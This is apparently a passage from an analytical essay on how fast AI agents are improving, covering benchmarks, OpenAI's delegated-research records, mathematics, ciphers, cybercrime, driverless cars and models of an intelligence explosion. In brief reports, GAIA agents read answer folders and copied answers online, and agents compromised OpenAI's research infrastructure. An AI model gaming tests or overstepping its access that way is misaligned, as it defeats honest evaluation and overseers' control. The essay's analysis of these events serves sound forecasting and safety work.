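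Princeton also fixed faults in its tests. An audit found that agents working on GAIA could open a folder containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to websites with copies of them. A missing piece of software had also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. If these faults had remained, a model could have appeared to leap ahead only because it was the first to find the answers.

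### Two results that look like jumps

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a much more abrupt change. The cyber range is a simulated company network for testing attacks and defenses, with strengthened security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten the institute's small and weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

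The conditions favored the models. The institute turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result doesn't show how often they would succeed against a company whose security staff could respond. It also counts only completed runs, so how the others would have ended is unknown.

Going from no successes to complete success does not require an equally abrupt change in the agent. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has 20 stages and that one failure ends it. An agent that passes each stage 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of runs, so ten runs would probably all fail. At 99.5% per stage, it succeeds in 90% of runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol had usually come close to finishing before it failed, better reliability could explain most of the change.

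However, the institute reports that both successful models did original security research during the test, which suggests that at least one stage may have needed an ability GPT-5.6 Sol lacked. The outcome of the test jumped under either explanation, but records of where GPT-5.6 Sol's runs ended would help to decide between them.

GPT-6 Astra also beat an explicit forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the time horizon for such answers could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra's is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes.

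Even the lowest of these figures is above the forecast for 2028, so this result fits the definition of a jump better than anything in METR's main trend. The model improved most on problems that require several steps of reasoning in a row. But GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything in the test, so its horizon is hard to estimate, and one surprising model isn't enough to tell whether later ones will continue at the new pace.

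### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

Researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier, about language models that seemed to gain abilities suddenly as they grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores began to rise steeply at about 13 billion parameters.

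Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and that the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. An all-or-nothing score counts the answer only if all ten digits are right:

| Digits right | Whole answers right | Expected successes in 200 questions |
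|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6 |
| 80% | 11% | 21 |
| 90% | 35% | 70 |
| 99% | 90% | 181 |

The share of digits a model gets right rises steadily, but a tester who counts only fully correct answers sees almost nothing until that share reaches 70%, and then sees the ability appear. With only 200 questions, the weakest model would probably score exactly zero, although its true ability is slightly above that.

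When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, its improvement looked much less sudden. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for close answers. The researchers also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by using similarly strict scoring rules.

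Wei and colleagues had mentioned that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. Later work made the case much stronger, but it did not prove that every ability grows smoothly. Finding a smooth score after an ability has appeared is also easier than knowing beforehand which score to watch. A forecaster in 2020 could have counted correct digits, but there is no obvious equivalent for running a company.

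### Ability has no natural scale

Both sides of that argument assume that there is a true amount of ability, which a score measures well or badly. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that ability has no natural scale. Length has one because lengths can be added: two one-meter rods laid end to end are as long as a two-meter rod. There is no equivalent way to add two programmers' abilities. A test can show that one agent is better than another, but we have to choose a scale before we can say that one gap in ability is twice as large as another.

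The table below uses METR's formula to show how much this choice matters. It follows a series of agents, each with twice the horizon of the one before, and assumes that the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, about the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

| 50% horizon (hours) | Doublings since the start | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14% |
| 2 | 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 2 | 36% |
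| 8 | 3 | 50% |
| 16 | 4 | 64% |
| 32 | 5 | 77% |
| 64 | 6 | 86% |

If these agents are released four months apart, progress accelerates in the first column and is steady in the second. In the third, it accelerates until the middle and then slows. All three columns rank the agents in the same order, so we cannot tell from the results alone which one shows the true speed.

Human working time is an easy measure to understand, but equal steps in time are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult. This may explain some of the acceleration around 2024, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to a working week, because the best models had passed that range by early 2025.

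Comparing predicted dates with actual ones avoids part of the problem. If researchers predict that models will reach a certain score in 2028 and one reaches it in 2026, the result is early whatever scale they use. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's result without written reasoning came more than a year earlier than predicted. The choice of scale still affects the forecast itself, because extending a straight line on different scales gives different dates.

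A sharp jump in a score may also reflect a real jump in usefulness, even if the agent improved smoothly. Suppose an agent fills in payments to ten-digit account numbers. One wrong digit makes the number worthless, so a company cares about the share of account numbers that are entirely correct. As accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 99%, that share rises from 11% to 90%, and a useless agent becomes helpful. The company could have seen this coming by tracking accuracy per digit, but it needs the share of fully correct numbers to know when it has happened. The network test is similar, because an attack that fails at the last barrier never reaches what the barrier protects.

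For other work, an all-or-nothing score creates a threshold that does not exist in practice. When an agent translates a report, each additional correct sentence saves the editor a little time, including the last. METR's 50% success threshold is also a convention. An agent can save time at a much lower success rate if its work is quick to check, but a company that sends payments without checking them might need more than 99.9%.

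## What records and cases of agents at work show

Researchers usually test agents on tasks that a program can grade. At work, people also give agents vague requests, half-formed ideas and problems that may have no solution. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents handle such work. In a few fields outside those companies, agents have changed what people can do within weeks.

### OpenAI's record of delegated research

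OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the research tasks that the company's staff give them without a person stepping in. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

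Agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Much of monitoring is watching for known faults, while code that serves a model has to be fast, correct and compatible with a large existing system.

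OpenAI used an AI agent to assess these tasks. Its earlier report of the same name, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains the method. The agent read records of researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and looked for evidence of how the task had turned out. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for the November figures, so some details may differ.

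Leaving out uncertain cases probably skews the results toward tasks that are easy to check. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, and the grader finds 35 successes, 35 failures and 30 it can't classify. The reported success rate, which excludes those 30, is 50%. If only six of them succeeded, the true rate is 41%.

Counting only unaided successes has the opposite effect. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A task that needed one hint from a researcher doesn't count toward the 35%, even if the agent saved that researcher most of a day.

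The rise since March is harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent completes 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones, and never improves. If clear tasks grow from 26% to 72% of requests, its overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, the increase OpenAI measured. Changes in what researchers delegate could also have hidden some progress. OpenAI's September figures suggest that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, which would tend to lower the success rate.

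Researchers' behavior is better evidence that agents have become more useful. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices. Long running times can also mean wasted effort. However, attendance also fell during 2026 at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and one team stopped holding them.

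Agents contributed least to decisions about what to work on. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text they produced between January and August, and researchers interviewed for the November report still criticized their judgment and complained of "AI slop". When the interviewees discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. For that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

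### From success rates to time horizons

METR's curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. The estimates below assume that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
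| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is somewhat slower than METR's latest trend, a doubling every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely changed. Success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, so most of the improvement was on long tasks, and agents still failed short ones fairly often. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures because both bands of tasks are much longer than 16 minutes.

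Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research and development while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which leaves about 12% that agents handled alone.

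Google counted code changes of every size, whereas OpenAI's 46% covers tasks in one range of lengths, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's agents are four times as independent as Google's. An engineer may count as having contributed whether they spend 30 seconds redirecting an agent or rewrite half its code.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, combined the two companies' figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He had already argued against rapid self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). For the new comparison, he converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, into a METR time horizon. The ratios at 80% success, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, come from this conversion.

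Those ratios compare each company's records with the models its own staff were using. Naam also estimated that the best model available anywhere on September 1 had a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's success rates imply a similar horizon of 16 minutes.

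Naam attributes the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. Benchmark tasks need a clear right answer, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Critics have given three other explanations for the gap.

One explanation is that the Epoch index may convert poorly into time horizons. METR's own results allow a rough check without the index. They put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, a working week. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as was typical of earlier models, it is eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That is more than the 33-fold gap, so a poor conversion explains little of it. A poor conversion may explain more of the 133-fold gap, which is based on a horizon of 26.7 hours, over three times as long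 as eight.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could help explain why, in Naam's estimates, the best model anywhere did about four times as well as the models that staff at those two companies were using. It can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which don't involve Anthropic's models.

Naam criticizes Anthropic for releasing less detailed data. The Rundown AI reports that the share of AI research and development led by Claude, according to Anthropic's index, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings. A task can therefore count as led by Claude even if OpenAI's method would have recorded a human intervention.

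The strongest reply is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a method work when it can't. Even a small share of such tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon, because if 19% of tasks are impossible, an agent can fail only about 1% more and still succeed at 80%. The table shows how this would affect an agent whose horizons on possible tasks are 40 hours at 50% success and eight hours at 80%.

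| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Success on tasks of 2–4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 40 hours | 91% |
| 10% | 3.6 hours | 31 hours | 82% |
| 15% | 1.6 hours | 26 hours | 77% |
| 19% | 15 minutes | 23 hours | 73% |

If 19% of requests were impossible, Naam's gap at 80% success would almost disappear. But agents would then complete 73% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed only 46%. To explain that figure, about half of those tasks would have to be impossible, along with nearly 60% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Long requests may well be vaguer than short ones, but skilled researchers seem unlikely to have delegated so many impossible tasks.

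Impossible tasks would cut the horizon at 50% success only from 40 hours to 23, while OpenAI's records imply a horizon of 2.2 hours. Other causes must explain the remaining gap, which is about tenfold. One is that METR times people who are new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher may already know the code. If the researcher needs a fifth as long, a 23-hour task on METR's scale would take less than five hours on OpenAI's, and the gap would shrink to about twofold. Strict graders, unclear instructions and missing background information could account for the rest.

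Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that an agent with a long benchmark horizon can't necessarily do jobs of that length inside a company. The exact ratios are much less certain. An 80% horizon is especially unstable when many failures have nothing to do with task length. In the example above, raising the share of impossible tasks from 18% to 19% would cut the horizon by more than half. A slight change in what researchers ask for could therefore hide months of progress.

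OpenAI could settle much of this by giving a random sample of the same requests to its own researchers. People often fail long tasks too, and almost half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks failed. If researchers completed only 60% of the requests that take four to eight hours, an agent's 35% would look far better than it does compared with 100%.

### Freelance projects

Paid projects are another way to test agents, because a client has already decided that the work is possible and worth paying for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, building designs, games and data analysis. The projects had taken about 29 hours on average. Agents received the same brief and files, and human graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

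Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. The longest time horizons METR had measured by then were a little over two hours. On METR's curve, an agent with a time horizon of that length would complete about 20% of tasks as long as the median project, which took 11.5 hours. Manus's actual success rate was about an eighth of that.

Many of these projects require agents to see whether a design or video looks right, which they do poorly. METR found the same weakness when agents operated a computer by sight. Each project also had to be acceptable as a whole, so one missing file could cause it to fail even if the rest was good. Manus and its rivals came before the models that programmers began to rely on in November 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can earn now. But the test is a second example, this time from outside AI research, of agents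 doing much worse on real jobs than software benchmarks suggest.

### Mathematics

Agents have advanced fastest in some fields where a result is hard to find but easy to check. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. The proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that a computer checked it.

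If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years of continuous work. A large team suits such a problem because it can try thousands of approaches at once, and it doesn't matter if most of the approaches fail. A program that checks formal proofs then rejects the incorrect ones, so a mathematician doesn't have to read every attempt.

How much the agents achieved depends partly on where the main idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. The agents carried out an extremely difficult plan either way, but they showed much less skill at planning if the method came from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

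A small team could also make progress. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes a proof that Buckmaster and Alpöge released on November 20. It shows that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, and a computer can check this proof too.

OpenAI's next release gives a better idea of how often a model succeeds. On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. He also reports that most problems got a single prompt, so the results probably owe more to the model itself than to a large team or an elaborate scaffold.

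In mathematics, a 9% success rate was enough to produce hundreds of results, though it would make an agent useless in many jobs. A failed attempt at a mathematical problem does no damage, and a successful one can be used forever. The problems were also separate, so the 91% left unsolved didn't hold up the rest.

Checking was still a bottleneck. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. That leaves roughly 400 for people to read. If each took a specialist a week, one person would need about eight years to read them all. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that day, according to The Rundown AI, and made further corrections later in October.

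### Historical ciphers

In the fall of 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of old ciphers. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

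A solution to a long cipher is easy to recognize. In the simplest kind, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, too many for anyone to try them all. But ordinary English is so predictable that each letter of the message rules out all but about one in nine of the remaining keys. After 28 letters, usually only one key still produces sensible text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked this out in the 1940s. The same principle applies to historical codes, though they often use hundreds of symbols and so need longer messages.

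Better models probably made the difference, since one person with one commercial model could now do the work in an afternoon. Solving an old cipher requires reading faded handwriting, knowing the spelling and names of the period, guessing the type of code and writing programs to test the guesses. Few people have all of these skills, and fewer still have time to use them on a minor letter. The case resembles the overhang argument, because models that were already good at most of these skills would have become useful for ciphers once their weakest skill was good enough.

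Some of the speed, however, came from a backlog. Many of the letters may have gone unread because few experts had worked on them, and such a backlog can disappear quickly once labor becomes cheap. Archivists would then have to find new ciphers before anyone could solve them. The number of ciphers solved in October is therefore a poor guide to the number solved in a normal month next year.

### Cybercrime

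AI agents can help criminals just by making existing kinds of attack much cheaper. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

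An attacker can profit even when very few attempts succeed, provided each attempt costs little. Suppose an attempt to break into a company costs $500 of skilled labor and works once in 1,000 tries. Each success then costs $500,000 on average, so few criminals will bother. If an agent can make the same attempt for $5 and succeeds just as often, each success costs $5,000, which makes it worth attacking thousands of small companies.

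An attacker also finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, and usually loses little if it fails. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber-range tests show that the strongest models can do much more than this, but the recent crime wave doesn't seem to have required those extra capabilities.

Figures from Japan suggest that successful attacks have increased sharply. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. This is at least an eightfold increase in the daily rate.

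Investigators think many of these breaches involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many. A single flaw in widely used software can lead to hundreds of reports in a week, and companies may report more readily when attacks are in the news. The British and Japanese evidence is stronger together because both point to a rise at around the same time. Neither shows how much of the rise came from better models rather than from cheaper access or criminals learning from one another.

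### Driverless cars

Driving requires a much higher success rate. Google began its driverless-car project, now Waymo, in 2009, and Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The cars could handle most ordinary traffic long before then. Engineers spent much of those 11 years on situations that a car may meet only once in many thousands of miles, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

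Waymo's robotaxis now have a very good safety record on average. The company reports that they had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

On November 11, though, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix for one of them, according to Carscoops.

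The freeway incident shows how errors by copies of the same system differ from human errors. If a software update makes one Waymo misread a road closure, every other Waymo that arrives may do the same, whereas most human drivers will correctly read a sign that one of them has misread. Waymo has a low average crash rate, but that average can't rule out a fault that appears only in certain places and affects many cars at once.

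Rare failures also take a long time to measure. If a system has gone n miles without a certain kind of accident, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about

3 / n

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Waymo took until 2026 to cover roughly that distance. An ordinary software improvement could be ready in a week, but proving that it reduced rare accidents could take years.

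Developers of agents face a milder version of this problem. At half a million rides a week, a fault that affects one ride in a million will occur about once every two weeks, and a company with thousands of agents can quickly reach a similar number of actions. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A success rate such as 46% doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from a program that doesn't run.

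This suggests which office jobs could change as fast as mathematics and which will take longer. An agent that searches thousands of contracts for savings can be useful even if most of its suggestions are wrong, as long as a lawyer can check each one quickly. An agent that sends payments or changes patients' prescriptions may need years of records before anyone will let it work alone, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Companies can shorten that wait by limiting what the agent may do, much as Waymo kept operating on city streets.

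### How cases come to notice

The cases of mathematics, ciphers and cybercrime are well known partly because those fields changed so fast. Suppose people try agents in 200 fields, and each field has a 2% chance of changing abruptly in any given year. About four fields would change abruptly in a year. If reporters write about those four, readers might conclude that agents are transforming every field, although about 196 saw no abrupt change that year.

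Some failures also go unreported. A company that gives up on an agent after three months rarely publishes an account of it, and a criminal whose agent can't get into any network doesn't report the attempt. Success stories usually leave out how many earlier attempts there were, how much those attempts cost and how much people helped. OpenAI and Waymo choose which of their own records to release, and both have a commercial interest in the results.

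Counts are more informative when they cover every attempt. OpenAI's mathematics release is one of the few where we know roughly how many problems the model failed to solve, although OpenAI chose the problems. Waymo's mileage includes uneventful trips as well as crashes. Tomokiyo's list may be the fairest sample, because Tomokiyo collected the ciphers without knowing which ones AI could solve. Researchers could do the same for ordinary work by listing unfinished jobs in law, medicine and engineering now, and recording each year which ones agents have completed.

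## Models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI research produces better AI, whereas solving an old cipher doesn't make an agent better at solving the next one. If agents help build a stronger model, that model can do more of the work of building the next one. This research feedback loop is the main reason some people think a modest improvement in agents could lead to a fast transition.

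### The loop as an equation

Suppose an agent finds a way to train a model with half the usual computing power. The developer can then train a better model on the same chips and use it as a researcher. The new model may produce better ideas than the old one, but the easiest improvements have already been made. The next advance will come sooner than the last if the research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

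Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an equation of a kind common in growth economics, in which the growth rate of software is proportional to

R^λ / A^β

Here λ is the return to research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.8, doubling research effort raises the growth rate by 74%. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces.

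Now suppose that AI does all the research and that software twice as good supplies twice the effort. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

If β is 1, each doubling of software takes 13% less time than the last when λ is 1.2, and 15% more when λ is 0.8. The table shows the total time each improvement takes if β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

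| Improvement in software | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32 times | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 1,000 times | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 million times | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. Real software would reach some limit first. In the last column, progress slows even though AI does all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

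The two values of λ are only examples. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work, which would put λ below 1. Doublings still get shorter as long as λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last.

While people still do much of the research, better software adds less to the total effort. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by φ percent. Growth then speeds up by itself only if

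φ × λ / β > 1

With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, the loop accelerates only if φ exceeds 0.83. A modest gain in agents' reliability that raised φ from 0.8 to 0.9 would therefore turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one. Each doubling would take 5% less time than the last instead of 3% more, so a fast transition could begin without a jump that many people would notice.

Many writers call this loop "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about what counts. Some apply the term to any help that AI gives to AI research, and others only to AI that improves itself without people (METR, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the second meaning and states that the company has not yet reached that point. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and instead ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up with no growth in staff or computing power.

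### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio λ/β is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, used a middle value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In its simulations, AI speeding up AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

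Davidson and Houlden also describe what a million-fold improvement in software might mean. A developer might go from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast as a person. But they call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers. In a later comment on the paper, one of them agreed that the limits of software are much more uncertain than they had assumed in the simulations, which makes very large explosions more likely than in the published figures.

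Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β from two growth rates. If software has been growing at a steady rate, the growing effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so

λ / β = (growth rate of software) / (growth rate of research effort)

Research effort includes people and the chips they use for experiments, and both have roughly tripled each year at the leading developers. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of pretraining also tripled each year. Because research effort and efficiency grew at about the same rate, λ/β is about 1.

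Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate φ. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If λ/β is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate from engineers' own reports that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Doubling software efficiency therefore adds only about 50% to research effort, so φ is about 0.6 and the loop fades.

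Other published estimates of software progress lead to different answers. The table keeps φ at 0.6 and assumes that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied λ/β | Strength of the loop (φ × λ/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
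| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

If the highest estimate is right, the loop may already sustain itself. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year, which would lower λ/β again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the gain in productivity per point is rising, so the loop could soon sustain itself even if it was too weak to do so in September.

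### The need for experiments

The main objection to a runaway loop is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A developer can copy a model thousands of times, but that doesn't create more chips. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing already went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

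How much this matters depends on how well additional thinking can replace additional experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this, just as it measured how well one kind of work could replace another in the theory of bottlenecks. Suppose that labor and experiments matter equally at the start, and that the developer adds AI labor without adding any chips. Research effort then grows as follows:

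| Substitution between labor and experiments | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | no change | no change |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited AI labor can at most double research effort. If σ is 2, the chip shortage slows the loop but does not stop it.

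Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Using the first version of their model, they found that labor and computing power substitute easily for each other. Using the second, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI models, they found that the two are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

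The two versions differ over how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test a new training method on a small model, more efficient training lets the same chips run more tests. If they must test it on something close to the largest current model, each test grows along with that model, and the compute savings disappear. A study of past progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite found larger efficiency gains for large models than for small ones, so researchers who test only small models may miss some of the best ideas.

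Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that developers could find ways around both the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a new model. Training time matters more as progress speeds up. In the example with λ at 1.2, once software has improved 32-fold, doubling it again takes only three months. If a full training run also takes three months, the developer must shorten the run or improve an existing model instead to use new methods as fast as researchers find them.

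The supply of chips can also grow. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power. This second feedback loop is slower because it requires building factories and power plants, but it means that a shortage of chips may delay an acceleration without preventing it.

Human judgment may run short too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software that makes AI researchers more efficient to run from software that lets them do tasks only people could do before. If the tasks in a research project combine in fixed proportions, efficiency gains eventually stop helping, because the tasks that need people still limit the project's pace. If each doubling of software also halves the share of tasks that need people, research effort doubles, by the same arithmetic as in the 1/(1 − f) rule. If the share falls by only 30% per doubling,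 effort rises by about 43%, which is too little to sustain the loop unless λ/β is about 2 or more.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

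METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

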